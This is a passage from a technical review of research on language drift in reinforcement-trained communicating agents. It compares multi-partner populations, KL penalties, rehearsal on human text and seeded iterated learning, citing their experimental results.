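| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 5.50 | 72.5% |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 5.56 | 72.6% |

The single pair's mean reciprocal rank fell by a quarter, while the communities' fell very little. The human answer stayed in the top ten about equally often in every system, so the drop came mostly from worse ordering among the top candidates.

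The researchers also asked 61 people to judge dialogues about 102 randomly chosen images. The judges ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and these are their average ranks:

| Quality judged | Human dialogues only | One questioner, one answerer | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
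| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last by a wide margin on every measure, including overall coherence. The other three systems were close together. Ranks give only an order, so they don't show how good any of the dialogues were. Unlike the judges in Das and colleagues' study, these judges also did not have to identify an image from a dialogue, so they could have missed pragmatic drift.

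### Was it the partners or the slower learning?

All three reinforcement-trained systems had the same total amount of training, so each answerer in a community of three received only about a third of the updates. With fewer updates from the reward, an answerer may simply have had less chance to drift. The MRR of 0.601 comes from these answerers, so it is weak evidence for the method.

The hub agents provide a fairer test because they took part in every dialogue, as the agents in the single pair did, so fewer updates cannot explain the differences between them. The lone answerer with three questioners had an MRR of 0.590, compared with 0.459 for the answerer in the single pair. People ranked its answers at 1.84 for relevance and 1.98 for grammar, compared with 3.77 and 3.75 for the single-pair answerer. The lone questioner with three answerers also did much better than the questioner in the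 single pair.

Slower partners might still preserve a common language. Each of the hub's partners changed about a third as fast as the partner in a single pair, so it probably stayed closer to the English it started with. A slow partner works somewhat like the frozen listener in the cartoon game, which made the speaker easier for people to understand. Separating this effect from the effect of variety would require training a single pair in which one agent learns at a third of the usual rate, which Agarwal and colleagues did not do.

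Training also stopped early, after ten passes with reinforcement. These followed the same gradual schedule as Das and colleagues, so human dialogue still supplied about 45% of the exchanges in this phase, and only the last pass had none. The single pair drifted even under these conditions, which makes the contrast with the communities more striking, but nobody knows whether the communities would have drifted too after another ten or fifty passes. The paper gives one score per system, without the variation between runs. It also didn't test a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether three partners protect English better than a penalty would, or whether combining the two works better than either alone.

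The single pair may have had little to gain from its private language. On the task of finding the right photograph among 40,000, all three reinforcement-trained systems performed steadily over the ten exchanges but did not improve as the questioner received more answers. If a private code barely improves performance with one partner and reduces it with others, training with two partners is enough to discourage the code. A game in which private codes greatly improve performance would be a harder test of training with multiple partners.

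### More listeners can mean more drift

In a recent experiment on colour words, however, semantic drift increased with the number of listeners. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained a speaker and its listeners on about 12,400 examples of people naming colours. The speaker then played a referential game with 1, 5 or 30 listeners, for the same total number of rounds. For each word, such as "green", the researchers measured drift as the distance between the centre of the colours the speaker gave that name and the centre of the colours people give it. The average distance over all words was 10.3 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was 39.7 with one listener, 42.0 with five and 49.2 with thirty.

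The speaker trained with each listener in a single block instead of meeting them at random, so it only had to communicate with one partner at a time. In that case, the incentive argument predicts little protection against drift. But it doesn't predict an increase, especially since each new listener had also learned the human colour names. One possible reason for the increase is that the speaker used fewer words when it had more listeners, about 22 with thirty listeners compared with 32 with one. Each remaining word then had to cover more colours, which could shift the centre of its range.

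More listeners did make the colour categories more regular in shape, and in that way more like human ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that communication in a group favours conventions that are consistent but not necessarily human. Better grounding in human usage limited drift more than adding listeners did. When the researchers repeated the examples of rare colour words until each word had at least 200, the distance after reinforcement fell to between 27 and 29, with almost no difference between one listener and thirty.

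*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) also reports the surprising result that a diverse population of listeners did not seem to put stronger pressure on a speaker. However, that speaker was inventing its language from scratch.

### Partners who need different things

Jacob and colleagues varied what the partners needed to say. They began with a signalling game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and orders an executor to "push red" or "push blue". Each shape has one correct button. Let $p$ be the probability that the instructor gives the right order, and $q$ the probability that the executor obeys orders in their English sense. The pair succeeds if the executor obeys a right order or disobeys a wrong one, so the expected reward is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ up to a constant factor, as in the game with a cup and a key. The slope of this reward is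 $2q-1$ in $p$ and $2p-1$ in $q$.

Suppose the executor has learned English fairly well, with $q=0.8$, but the instructor does not know the game and gives the right order only 10% of the time. The executor's slope is then −0.8, so reward teaches it to do the opposite of what it hears. The instructor's slope is +0.6, so the instructor is meanwhile learning to give better orders. If both learn at the same rate, adding the slopes shows which change wins:

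$$\frac{d(p+q)}{dt}=2\,(p+q-1)$$

If $p+q$ starts above or below 1, it keeps moving further from 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends with reversed meanings whenever it starts below 1. In this example it starts at 0.9, so "push red" comes to mean blue. The executor started with good English, but the instructor's poor strategy corrupted it.

The researchers then add a second game in which the correct buttons are swapped. The two games share one executor but have separate instructors, which start with the same habits. Habits that give the right order 10% of the time in the original game give it 90% of the time in the new one. The executor's slopes in the two games are −0.8 and +0.8, which cancel, so at first the executor does not change. Because it obeys more than half the time, each instructor learns to give the right orders in its own game, and from then on both games reward obedience.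 Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts with $q$ above one half never drifts in this setting, as long as the two instructors start with the same habits, whatever those habits are.

A second instructor for the same game would not have helped, because its slope would also be −0.8 and the two slopes would not cancel. It can even do harm, because if each round uses one of the two instructors at random, each instructor learns half as often while the executor still learns in every round. When training starts from $q=0.8$ and $p=0.25$, an executor with one instructor recovers its English, but by the same equations one with two such instructors loses it.

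The proofs cover a very small model in which each agent has a single adjustable number and the games are exact opposites. In this model, an executor that starts with good English drifts only if its instructor does worse than chance. Such an instructor is ignorant of the task rather than bad at speaking.

Jacob and colleagues therefore tried the idea in their strategy game, where an instructor commands an army through an executor. They trained one executor with three instructors, each playing its own version of the game with different strengths for each type of unit. The total probability of building the wrong unit was 1.98, down from 2.98 for an executor trained on the original game alone. In the original game, an executor gains slightly by mistakenly building spearmen instead of swordsmen. In one of the other versions, swordsmen have the attack strengths that dragons normally have, so the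 same mistake should be a disadvantage.

The researchers also paired the executors with instructors they had not trained with. One imitated people, and the others had learned versions of the game that were new to the executors. The table gives the percentage of games won:

| Unfamiliar instructor | Executor from one game | Same, with three times the training | Executor from three games |
|---|---|---|---|
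| Imitates people, original game | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on version D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on version E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on version F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor from three games played 15,000 rounds of each version. It leads an executor with the same total practice in one game by between 1.5 and 4.2 points, and one with a third as much practice by 12 to 15 points, so extra practice appears to explain most of the larger lead. Each figure comes from 2,000 games, so the smallest of these differences could be chance. The executor did depend on its orders, because it won only 33.2% of games on version D when the instructor chose orders at random.

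The experiment therefore suggests that training on several games at once helps modestly. It did not include a condition in which three instructors all played the original game, so only the small model separates the effect of different needs from the effect of having more partners.

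## When does a whole population drift, and what prevents it?

Training with several partners discourages any single agent from drifting away from the common language. It does much less to stop all the agents from drifting together, because a new code doesn't hurt communication once every partner knows it. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, suspect that this usually happens in a static population, one that keeps the same members throughout training. The agents differ at first because their networks start from different random numbers. With enough training, they adapt to one another and settle on shared conventions that outsiders don't know, and communicating with a different member becomes no harder than communicating with the same partner again.

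### How a fixed population loses its differences

The game with a cup and a key shows how this can happen. Let speaker $i$ use the English word with probability $p_i$, and let listener $j$ take words in their English sense with probability $q_j$. If all speakers meet all listeners equally often, the slope of every speaker's expected reward is $2\bar q-1$ and the slope of every listener's is $2\bar p-1$, where the bars mark averages over the population. Reward therefore pushes all the speakers in the same direction at any moment. If everyone learns at the same speed, the sum $\bar p+\bar q$ moves away from 1 just as $p+q$ does for a single pair, at least until agents begin to reach 0 or 1. Generally, a population whose sum starts above 1 ends up using English, and one whose sum starts below 1 ends up using the swapped code. In both cases, all members end up using the same code and understand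 each other perfectly.

Population size matters here only because it averages out the agents' starting habits. Suppose pretraining leaves each agent with a probability of following English usage that varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a single pair, the speaker's and listener's probabilities then sum to less than 1 about 24% of the time. With ten speakers and ten listeners, the sum of the two groups' averages falls below 1 only about 1% of the time. If the typical starting probability were 0.4, the larger population would almost always swap the words. A large population therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but it preserves English only if the agents' initial habits are mostly English.

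Even that benefit disappears if the agents begin as copies of one pretrained network, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' visual dialogue experiment. Copies share the same mistakes, so averaging across them doesn't cancel those mistakes out.

### A population that keeps growing

Gupta and colleagues tried to keep a population varied by adding to it during training. They used two referential games. In the first, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener had to find it among nine distractors. In the second, the speaker received an English sentence and described it in German, and the listener had to find the original among 14 similar sentences. For each game the researchers had 5,000 human descriptions, which they used to pretrain a speaker and a listener. They then repeated four steps:

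1. Add the current speaker and the current listener to two buffers of past agents.
2. Train a "meta-listener" with all the speakers in the buffer, and a "meta-speaker" with all the listeners.
3. Train the current speaker on the game's reward with the meta-listener as its partner, and the current listener with the meta-speaker.
4. Train the current speaker and listener on the human descriptions again, then return to step 1.

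Each cycle had 60 updates in the second step, 80 in the third and 25 in the fourth. The buffers held up to 200 agents, sampled evenly from all those produced so far in training, so early speakers could still be partners long after later ones had changed.

The meta-speaker learns by meta-learning, which means training a network so that it can adapt quickly. If $J_L(\theta)$ is its loss when it plays with listener $L$, training minimises

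$$\sum_{L\in\text{buffer}} J_L\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla J_L(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the meta-speaker after one small adjustment of size $\alpha$ to that listener. Training therefore favours a starting point from which the speaker can adjust to any partner in the buffer. Before the tests, the researchers trained both meta-agents on the human descriptions again, in effect adjusting them to people.

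BLEU measured how closely the speakers' messages matched human captions and translations. Two of the baselines, seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play (S2P), use only one pair of agents. S2P alternates between training on reward and training on human text.

| Training | BLEU, English captions | BLEU, German translations |
|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| One pair, supervised self-play | 26.1 | 21.7 |
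| One pair, seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Static population with meta-learning | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with members periodically replaced by pretrained agents | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population with meta-learning | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The static population did no better than a single pair, which is consistent with the suspicion about fixed membership. The simpler method of replacing members with freshly pretrained agents gained 3.0 of the 3.9 BLEU points that separated the static and growing populations in the caption game. But BLEU seems to overstate how well the simpler method works. In the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, its speaker described a boy on a couch as "sitting bed and bed and bed", while the growing population's speaker wrote a sentence that mentioned the boy's white dress, the pizza and the black couch.

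No method in the table lowered BLEU, and a speaker that has seen only 5,000 captions has plenty of room to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about improving a weak speaker than about preserving a good one. The training signal also matters less than the table suggests. In the German game, the pretrained speaker rose from 20.8 to 24.6 BLEU without further training when it sampled each word from the 40 most likely ones instead of always choosing the most likely one. The growing population scored 25.2.

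Tests with people give more direct evidence about drift. Forty-five students played the photograph game, as listeners in 1,000 games with each artificial speaker and as speakers in 400 games with each artificial listener. The agents from the growing population did better than all the alternatives in both roles, and came closest to the success rate of two people playing together. The students never played consecutive games with the same agent, so they could not learn an agent's private habits, such as calling cats onions. The German game gave similar results with 100 messages per speaker.

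The listeners' task was easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded human descriptions that other students did not interpret consistently or that differed too much from the caption in the original collection. The artificial listeners had learned from captions in that collection, so the filter removed some of the wording they were least prepared for.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the procedure five times and tested the meta-agents in cross-play, pairing speakers with listeners from other runs. Success barely fell, whereas the static population's meta-agents did well with their own partners but inconsistently with others. All the runs had human descriptions in common, which probably made their agents more compatible.

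It is less clear whether the buffer worked by keeping the agents varied. The evidence is that the meta-listener's success varied more from speaker to speaker as the buffer grew. But the buffer kept early speakers, which had trained less, so this spread would widen as later speakers improved, even if they all used words the same way.

The human descriptions were essential, and their number mattered. When the other methods had only 2,000 descriptions in the photograph game, a pair trained on reward alone had the highest success rate, though its BLEU score was close to zero. With 5,000 descriptions, the growing population had a higher success rate than the pair. When there is too little human text, a private code can therefore remain the better way to earn reward.

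### A KL term inside a population

Gupta and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that combine a KL penalty with training in populations. They replaced the separate phases of training on human descriptions with a KL term that kept each agent close to its pretrained version. These agents found the right photograph about as often as agents trained with the full method.

The similarity is easier to understand from the direction of the KL divergence. The term was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite of the usual direction, and it expands to

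$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(m)\big]-H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term, the entropy of the reference, doesn't depend on the agent. Minimising the first term makes the reference's messages more probable under the agent, as supervised training on them would. The reference had learned from the 5,000 human descriptions, so the agent learned nearly the same thing from both variants, with one using human captions and the other a model's imitation of them.

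This direction is normally weak against private codes. In the earlier example with three messages, the code reached a 72% share at $\beta=0.1$. Gupta and colleagues weighted the reward at 0.1 and the KL term at 1, which corresponds to $\beta=10$ if both terms are on comparable scales. At $\beta=10$, the code in the example would keep a share of about one in a million.

The experiment measured only how often agents succeeded with each other, and a population that had drifted together could score just as well. The researchers did not report BLEU or human play for this variant, and they did not apply the same KL term to a single pair. Their result supports the claim that a population can learn the task under a KL term, but it does not show how much drift the KL term or population training prevents when the other is already in place.

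To protect a population's English, a KL term also needs a fixed reference. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) penalised each speaker for diverging from a moving average of its own past parameters. This made training much more stable. When the listener had to choose among 1,024 images, average success in training rose from 76.0% to 98.3%. But such a reference moves with the speaker, so it slows drift without pulling the speaker back towards English.

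### More agents are not enough

Larger human communities tend to have simpler and more regular languages, which led researchers to expect the same from larger populations of networks. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with agents that started without a language. They trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs, drew partners at random, and gave each agent the same average amount of training whatever the size of its population. Since ten pairs cost as much to train as ten separate runs of one pair, they also compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs. The table gives success on new images, in per cent:

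| Training | Faces (CelebA) | Varied photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| 10 pairs | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| 50 pairs | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8 | 96.7 |

Fifty pairs did slightly worse than ten on both collections. Imitation helped more than increasing the number of pairs. To add imitation, the researchers regularly took a few speakers, picked the one with the highest recent success, and trained the others to copy its messages.

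Imitation can reduce success, though. In a similar game with faces, Toquebiau and colleagues found that a light weight on imitation raised agreement between agents from 68% to 83% and lowered success from 98.6% to 97.4%. A weight five times as heavy raised agreement only to 87% and cut success to 89%. For agents that start with English, copying the most successful speaker could also spread a private code faster, if that speaker owes its success to one.

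A large population can weaken the effect of bringing in newcomers. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* trained speakers with one, two or ten listeners, periodically resetting one listener at a time to a blank state. New listeners learned the speaker's language most easily when it had developed with one listener and least easily when it had developed with ten. With ten listeners, each reset changes only a tenth of the speaker's audience, so the speaker is under less pressure to adjust its language.

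By contrast, *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that larger populations made agents' sketches intelligible to agents they had never met. A sketch can resemble the thing it depicts, which gives strangers common ground that arbitrary symbols don't. Pretrained agents also have common ground because they share English, so larger populations might help them more than they help agents trained from scratch.

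Two agents can sometimes get the benefits that a larger population brings if each also trains with its own copy. In the foraging game of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, this worked as well as adding a third agent. The two agents then succeeded with their copies in 96.8% of games, about as often as with each other. An agent that trains with its own copy has to understand its own messages, so it cannot send messages in one code and interpret them in another. Like a larger population, though, this training does not favour English over any other shared code.

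### Who learns fastest

Differences in learning speed matter more than the number of agents. *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which a speaker describes an object with four properties and a listener reconstructs it. The agents again started without a language. When all of them learned at the same speed, larger populations did not agree better, use more consistent messages, develop a more compositional code or handle new objects better.

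The researchers then varied how fast agents learned by changing the probability that an agent would update after each game. With two speakers and two listeners, fast speakers and slow listeners produced much better languages. The speakers nearly always used the same messages as each other, and they kept to one message per object. Slow speakers and fast listeners had the opposite effect.

Rita and colleagues explain this by considering the extremes. A very fast listener immediately learns whatever code the speaker uses, so any code that distinguishes the objects earns full reward, and improving it earns nothing more. A very slow listener hardly changes, so the speakers face a nearly fixed problem and tend to find the same few messages that work best.

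For agents that already know English, the same reasoning suggests that those with the better English should learn more slowly. The signalling game from the previous section gives a precise version. There, an executor that obeyed English orders 80% of the time met an instructor that gave the right order only 10% of the time, and they ended with reversed meanings. Suppose now that the instructor learns at speed $a$ and the executor at speed $b$. Writing $P=2p-1$ and $Q=2q-1$, so that positive values mean mostly English, the two equations become

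$$\frac{dP}{dt}=2aQ,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=2bP$$

and together they give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\sqrt a\,Q+\sqrt b\,P\big)=2\sqrt{ab}\,\big(\sqrt a\,Q+\sqrt b\,P\big)$$

The sum in brackets never changes sign, and the pair ends with English if it is positive. Here $Q=0.6$ and $P=-0.8$, so $\sqrt{a/b}$ must exceed $0.8/0.6$, and the instructor must therefore learn more than about 1.8 times as fast as the executor. If they learn at equal speeds, the executor loses its English before the instructor has learned the game.

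This may be why the frozen listener helped in the cartoon game, and why slower partners could have helped in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

When Rita and colleagues next gave each agent its own random learning speed, larger populations now did better. As populations grew from 2 to 20, agreement between speakers and consistency of messages rose from low to nearly perfect, and the code became 22% more compositional. Results also varied less from run to run, with the standard deviation of speaker agreement falling to a tenth of its previous value. A larger population is more likely to include a few very slow listeners, and the researchers suggest that these listeners force the speakers to organise their language.

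Even so, the large mixed populations did not beat the best small population with well-chosen learning speeds. Someone who wants to preserve English could therefore slow or freeze listeners that understand people well, rather than use twenty agents to get suitable speeds by chance. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured how orderly an invented language was and involved no human language.

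### When groups meet

A population can also consist of groups that mostly talk among themselves, and then it matters how often the groups meet. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained groups of agents separately until each group had its own language, then connected the groups. In their game, two agents each saw half of an image, exchanged messages, and then both had to pick the right caption out of ten.

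In the first experiment, two groups of ten agents were joined by letting some members play with the other group. Agents that never met anyone from the other group still learned to communicate with it, because their own partners' language had changed. When each possible link between the groups had a 10% chance of existing, communication across the groups succeeded 42% of the time after 200,000 games per agent. At 20%, the success rate reached 66%, and further links made almost no difference.

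When one group was clearly larger, the combined population adopted its language, and agents using the smaller group's original language could no longer communicate with anyone. Groups of equal or nearly equal size developed a mixed language that was simpler than either original.

Five groups of agents in a chain, each in contact only with its neighbours, did not develop a common language. Neighbouring groups understood each other almost as well as members of the same group did, but the groups at the two ends could not communicate. Doubling the size of the middle group brought its neighbours' languages closer together but made the end groups harder for distant groups to understand. A drift test that pairs agents only with their usual partners would not detect this split.

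In *Spatial community structure impedes language amalgamation in a population-based iterated learning model*, Sains, Houghton and Bullock (2023) estimated how much contact between groups a common language needs. Their agents learned from older agents' examples, with no reward for success, and gradually replaced them. Six groups of five agents reliably came to share one language when more than about 18% of communication was between groups. When the groups were arranged in a ring and communicated mostly with near neighbours, the threshold was 30% or higher.

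These percentages depend on the games and won't transfer to pretrained agents, but the majority effect probably will in part. If a few agents drift while most of their partners still use English, they lose reward until they return to it. Likewise, a few English speakers cannot bring a large drifted population back to English if they keep learning from it. The languages in Graesser and colleagues' study started out equally useful. A private code that earns more reward than English would have an advantage those languages lacked, and might spread from a minority.

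Human partners are usually a small minority in such training because their time is expensive. Unlike the artificial minority, they do not gradually give up English to suit the agents.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can settle on shared conventions without any training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran groups of 24 agents. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, using the same model for every agent in a group. In each round, two random agents each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five rounds but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. With three of the models, the whole group was using one letter within about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of 200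 also reached agreement.

These conventions exist only in the prompts, because the researchers never changed the models' weights. An agent whose record of past rounds is erased goes back to choosing as it did at the start. A KL penalty has no effect on such conventions, because it acts only while a model's weights are changing. A convention learned through reinforcement learning, by contrast, stays in the model and appears in conversations with people who never took part in the game.

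Testing agents individually did not reveal which convention a group would choose. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first round, indistinguishable from chance. By the third round they chose it 56% of the time, and the groups then tended to settle on M. This happened because agents that had failed with both letters were more likely to return to M than to Q. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Detecting drift in a group therefore requires testing the agents after they have interacted, as well as before.

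Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

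Agents that never change could plausibly protect English in a trained population too, since they would keep rewarding other agents for using it. But the wide range suggests that no fixed share of them would reliably work. A few might be enough to protect a word the model already prefers, while even a majority might fail to protect one it doesn't. It is unclear whether weight training follows the same pattern, because a network changes gradually over thousands of rounds, whereas these agents switched letters after a single failure about 97% of the time.

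Outside the laboratory, a group's language can change even when no member's language does. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 377,018 posts made over 100 days in 2026 in 42 forums on Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are AI agents. Posts became significantly more similar to one another in 12 forums and less similar in 8. The forums' vocabularies also became less alike, and posts across the site became more varied.

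The forums converged mainly because their membership changed, rather than because agents adopted local habits. Li and colleagues looked separately at agents that had posted in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These long-standing members did not become significantly more alike in any of the forums that had converged. Newcomers already resembled their chosen forum in their first post, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other forum. Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

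The study is observational, and its similarity score depends heavily on a post's topic. The study cannot show whether agents in a forum had begun to use words in senses an outsider would misunderstand. The researchers also could not see the agents' prompts, which may largely determine both where an agent posts and how it writes.

The same confusion could arise when researchers train a population and replace some members with freshly pretrained agents, as in one method Gupta and colleagues compared. The new agents' English hasn't drifted, so the population's average score can hold steady or improve while the remaining agents drift further. Tracking individual agents over time would separate the effect of adding new agents from changes in the existing ones.

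## Do rehearsal, relearning and resets do better than a fixed penalty?

A fixed KL penalty compares a model with the same frozen copy, called the reference, throughout training. Researchers have tried four other ways to manage drift: continuing to train on human text, relearning a language from a copy's messages, moving the model's parameters back towards earlier ones, and replacing the reference during training. The first three have beaten a penalty in some small tests, although several of those tests used a poor reference. Replacing the reference lets a model learn for longer but removes the limit on how far its language can drift.

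### Rehearsing human text

Supervised self-play (S2P) trains agents both on a task and on human text. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, introduced the term, in which "self-play" means that the agents play the game with each other. The simplest version adds two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{human}},\qquad L_{\text{human}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\text{human data}}\big[\log\pi(m\mid x)\big]$$

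The first loss falls as the agents do better at the task. The second, weighted by the coefficient $\alpha$, falls as the agent gives more probability to what people wrote. Other versions alternate blocks of self-play and human text.

Lowe and colleagues treat the two losses as constraints that the right language must satisfy together. They illustrate this with a game of ten objects and ten words, in which agents had correct examples for only four words. Agents that studied the examples before playing kept those four words and found sensible uses for others. Other agents invented a code first and studied the examples afterwards. They corrected the four words but did not adjust the rest, so different words ended up with the same meaning and the agents could no longer solve the game.

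But the examples fix the meanings of only the words they cover. In this game, the six remaining words can name the six remaining objects in 720 ways, all of which agree with the examples and earn full reward. In a larger game with photographs, Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents separately on 10,000 human examples and self-play. The agents still disagreed about many images and did slightly better with their own partners. A single agent trained to imitate all 50 did better than an agent from one run, perhaps because habits that differ between runs tend to cancel out.

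Rehearsal also has to continue throughout training. In the photograph game, performance in English usually fell after each block of self-play, then recovered and rose further after the next block of human text. Agents trained on the human data only at the start did much worse.

Like a KL penalty in the opposite direction to the usual one, rehearsal does little to keep out private codes. It also differs from the usual penalty in using human text itself rather than a model's imitation of it. And it acts on the inputs in the human dataset, whereas the penalty acts on the messages the agent sends in the game. In the translation game, the human text came from TED talks rather than captions, so rehearsal never directly constrained what the speaker wrote about an image.

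### Relearning from a copy

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) uses no human text after pretraining. Lu and colleagues applied it to the translation game by repeating five steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener.
2. Train the two copies together on the task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the copied speaker translate French sentences into English, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. Train the original speaker for 200 steps to imitate those translations.
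5. Train the original listener for 300 steps to understand the original speaker, then return to step 1 with the updated pair.

The original speaker therefore never trains on the task reward. It learns about the task only through the English that its copy produces.

The idea comes from iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A child who hears a limited number of sentences has to generalise from them, so regular patterns survive and arbitrary exceptions tend to die out. Neural networks generalise less reliably, so Lu and colleagues limited the number of imitation steps instead of the number of examples. In 200 steps, a speaker can learn changes that appear in most of its copy's messages, such as the usual phrasing of captions, but has little time to memorise those that appear in only a few.

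Choosing the most probable word also filters the language. If the copy would write "punk" instead of "child" 30% of the time, its most probable word is still "child", so the original never sees "punk". But if that probability reaches 51%, every such message contains "punk", and the original learns a stronger preference for it than the copy had. The copy therefore must not train for too long before the original imitates it. In a toy game with an invented language, an intermediate length of task training gave the best results, and Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results of longer training to copies that had already drifted.

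They also tested two ways for the original to imitate the copy. When it learned from the copy's chosen words, even very long imitation did little harm. When it instead matched the copy's probabilities for all possible words, long imitation made its language worse, presumably because it also learned the copy's less likely word choices.

SIL resembles a population whose members live one after another. A private habit lasts only if it is useful to the current pair and easy for the next speaker to learn. But unlike in Gupta and colleagues' growing population, speakers from different generations never play together, so a new speaker loses no reward if an old listener can't understand it.

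Passing a language down a chain of learners does not guarantee that it stays the same either. Lu and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that when each generation starts afresh, the final language depends on the learners' biases, not on the language the first generation spoke. They therefore start each generation from the previous speaker, which still has most of its pretrained English. They also tried starting every generation from the pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped improving.

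### SIL against rehearsal

Lu and colleagues compared the methods over five runs each:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| S2P, $\alpha=0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| S2P, $\alpha=1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| S2P, $\alpha=5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Task training alone lost 10.2 points of English according to the paper's text, but 14.9 when calculated from the scores in its table. SIL gained 12.6 points of German and kept its English. Rehearsal (S2P) at $\alpha=1$ did nearly as well, scoring 0.9 points below SIL in German and 0.3 above it in English. The main difference is that S2P needed the right $\alpha$, since a low value allowed drift and a high one limited the gain in German.

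Twenty-two people also chose between pairs of English translations. When they could see the French, they preferred SIL to S2P 63% of the time and to the pretrained speaker 60% of the time. When they could not, they preferred the pretrained speaker to SIL 59% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant. All the systems' translations did far worse than human ones.

Other measurements support the idea that imitation works as a filter. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the original speaker's English after imitation than to the copy's. But the protection lasted only while SIL continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task training alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising.

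Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, and it did worse than no penalty on both languages. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards variety, and removing that part improved both scores. Their reference was a language model trained on captions. It was not given the French sentence, so the penalty discouraged informative messages, as Havrylov and Titov's did. The result is therefore little evidence about a penalty whose reference is the pretrained translator itself.

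### What longer training revealed

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in both methods in a follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. They trained agents on the translation game for 200,000 steps. With S2P, the English score held up until about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed, and this happened repeatedly. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but reduced the German score.

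To look for a cause, the researchers compared the gradients of the two losses. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

$$\cos\phi=\frac{\nabla L_{\text{task}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{human}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{task}}\|\,\|\nabla L_{\text{human}}\|}$$

The cosine stayed around zero early in training, so a small step that improved one loss barely affected the other. It began to turn negative when the English collapsed, and from then on a small step that helped with the task tended to make human text less probable. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between TED talks and captions caused the conflict, but they say they don't know how conflicting gradients would trigger drift.

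Opposed gradients are also what one would expect from training that has gone well. At a minimum of the combined loss, the total gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{task}}=-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{human}}$$

and the cosine is exactly −1, unless both gradients are zero. A negative cosine therefore shows that the two goals have come into conflict, but it doesn't explain why the English collapsed instead of settling at a compromise.

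SIL avoided the collapse, but its speaker gave human translations a much lower probability than the S2P speaker did. The SIL speaker still produced English close to the human captions by BLEU, but it had become worse at predicting the range of things people write. It had drifted further than the S2P speaker as measured by the probability of human translations, which is close to Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift.

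Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL) combines SIL and S2P. The copy trains on the task and on human text at the same time, with $\alpha=0.5$, and the original speaker then imitates the copy's messages as before. This makes the copy less likely to drift from human language, and the original is never trained on two conflicting gradients. SSIL matched the German scores of the other methods, avoided the late collapse and finished with the highest English BLEU. It predicted human translations better than SIL, but not as well as S2P. Lu and colleagues also tried adding human text to the imitation step, but this was unstable and needed careful tuning.

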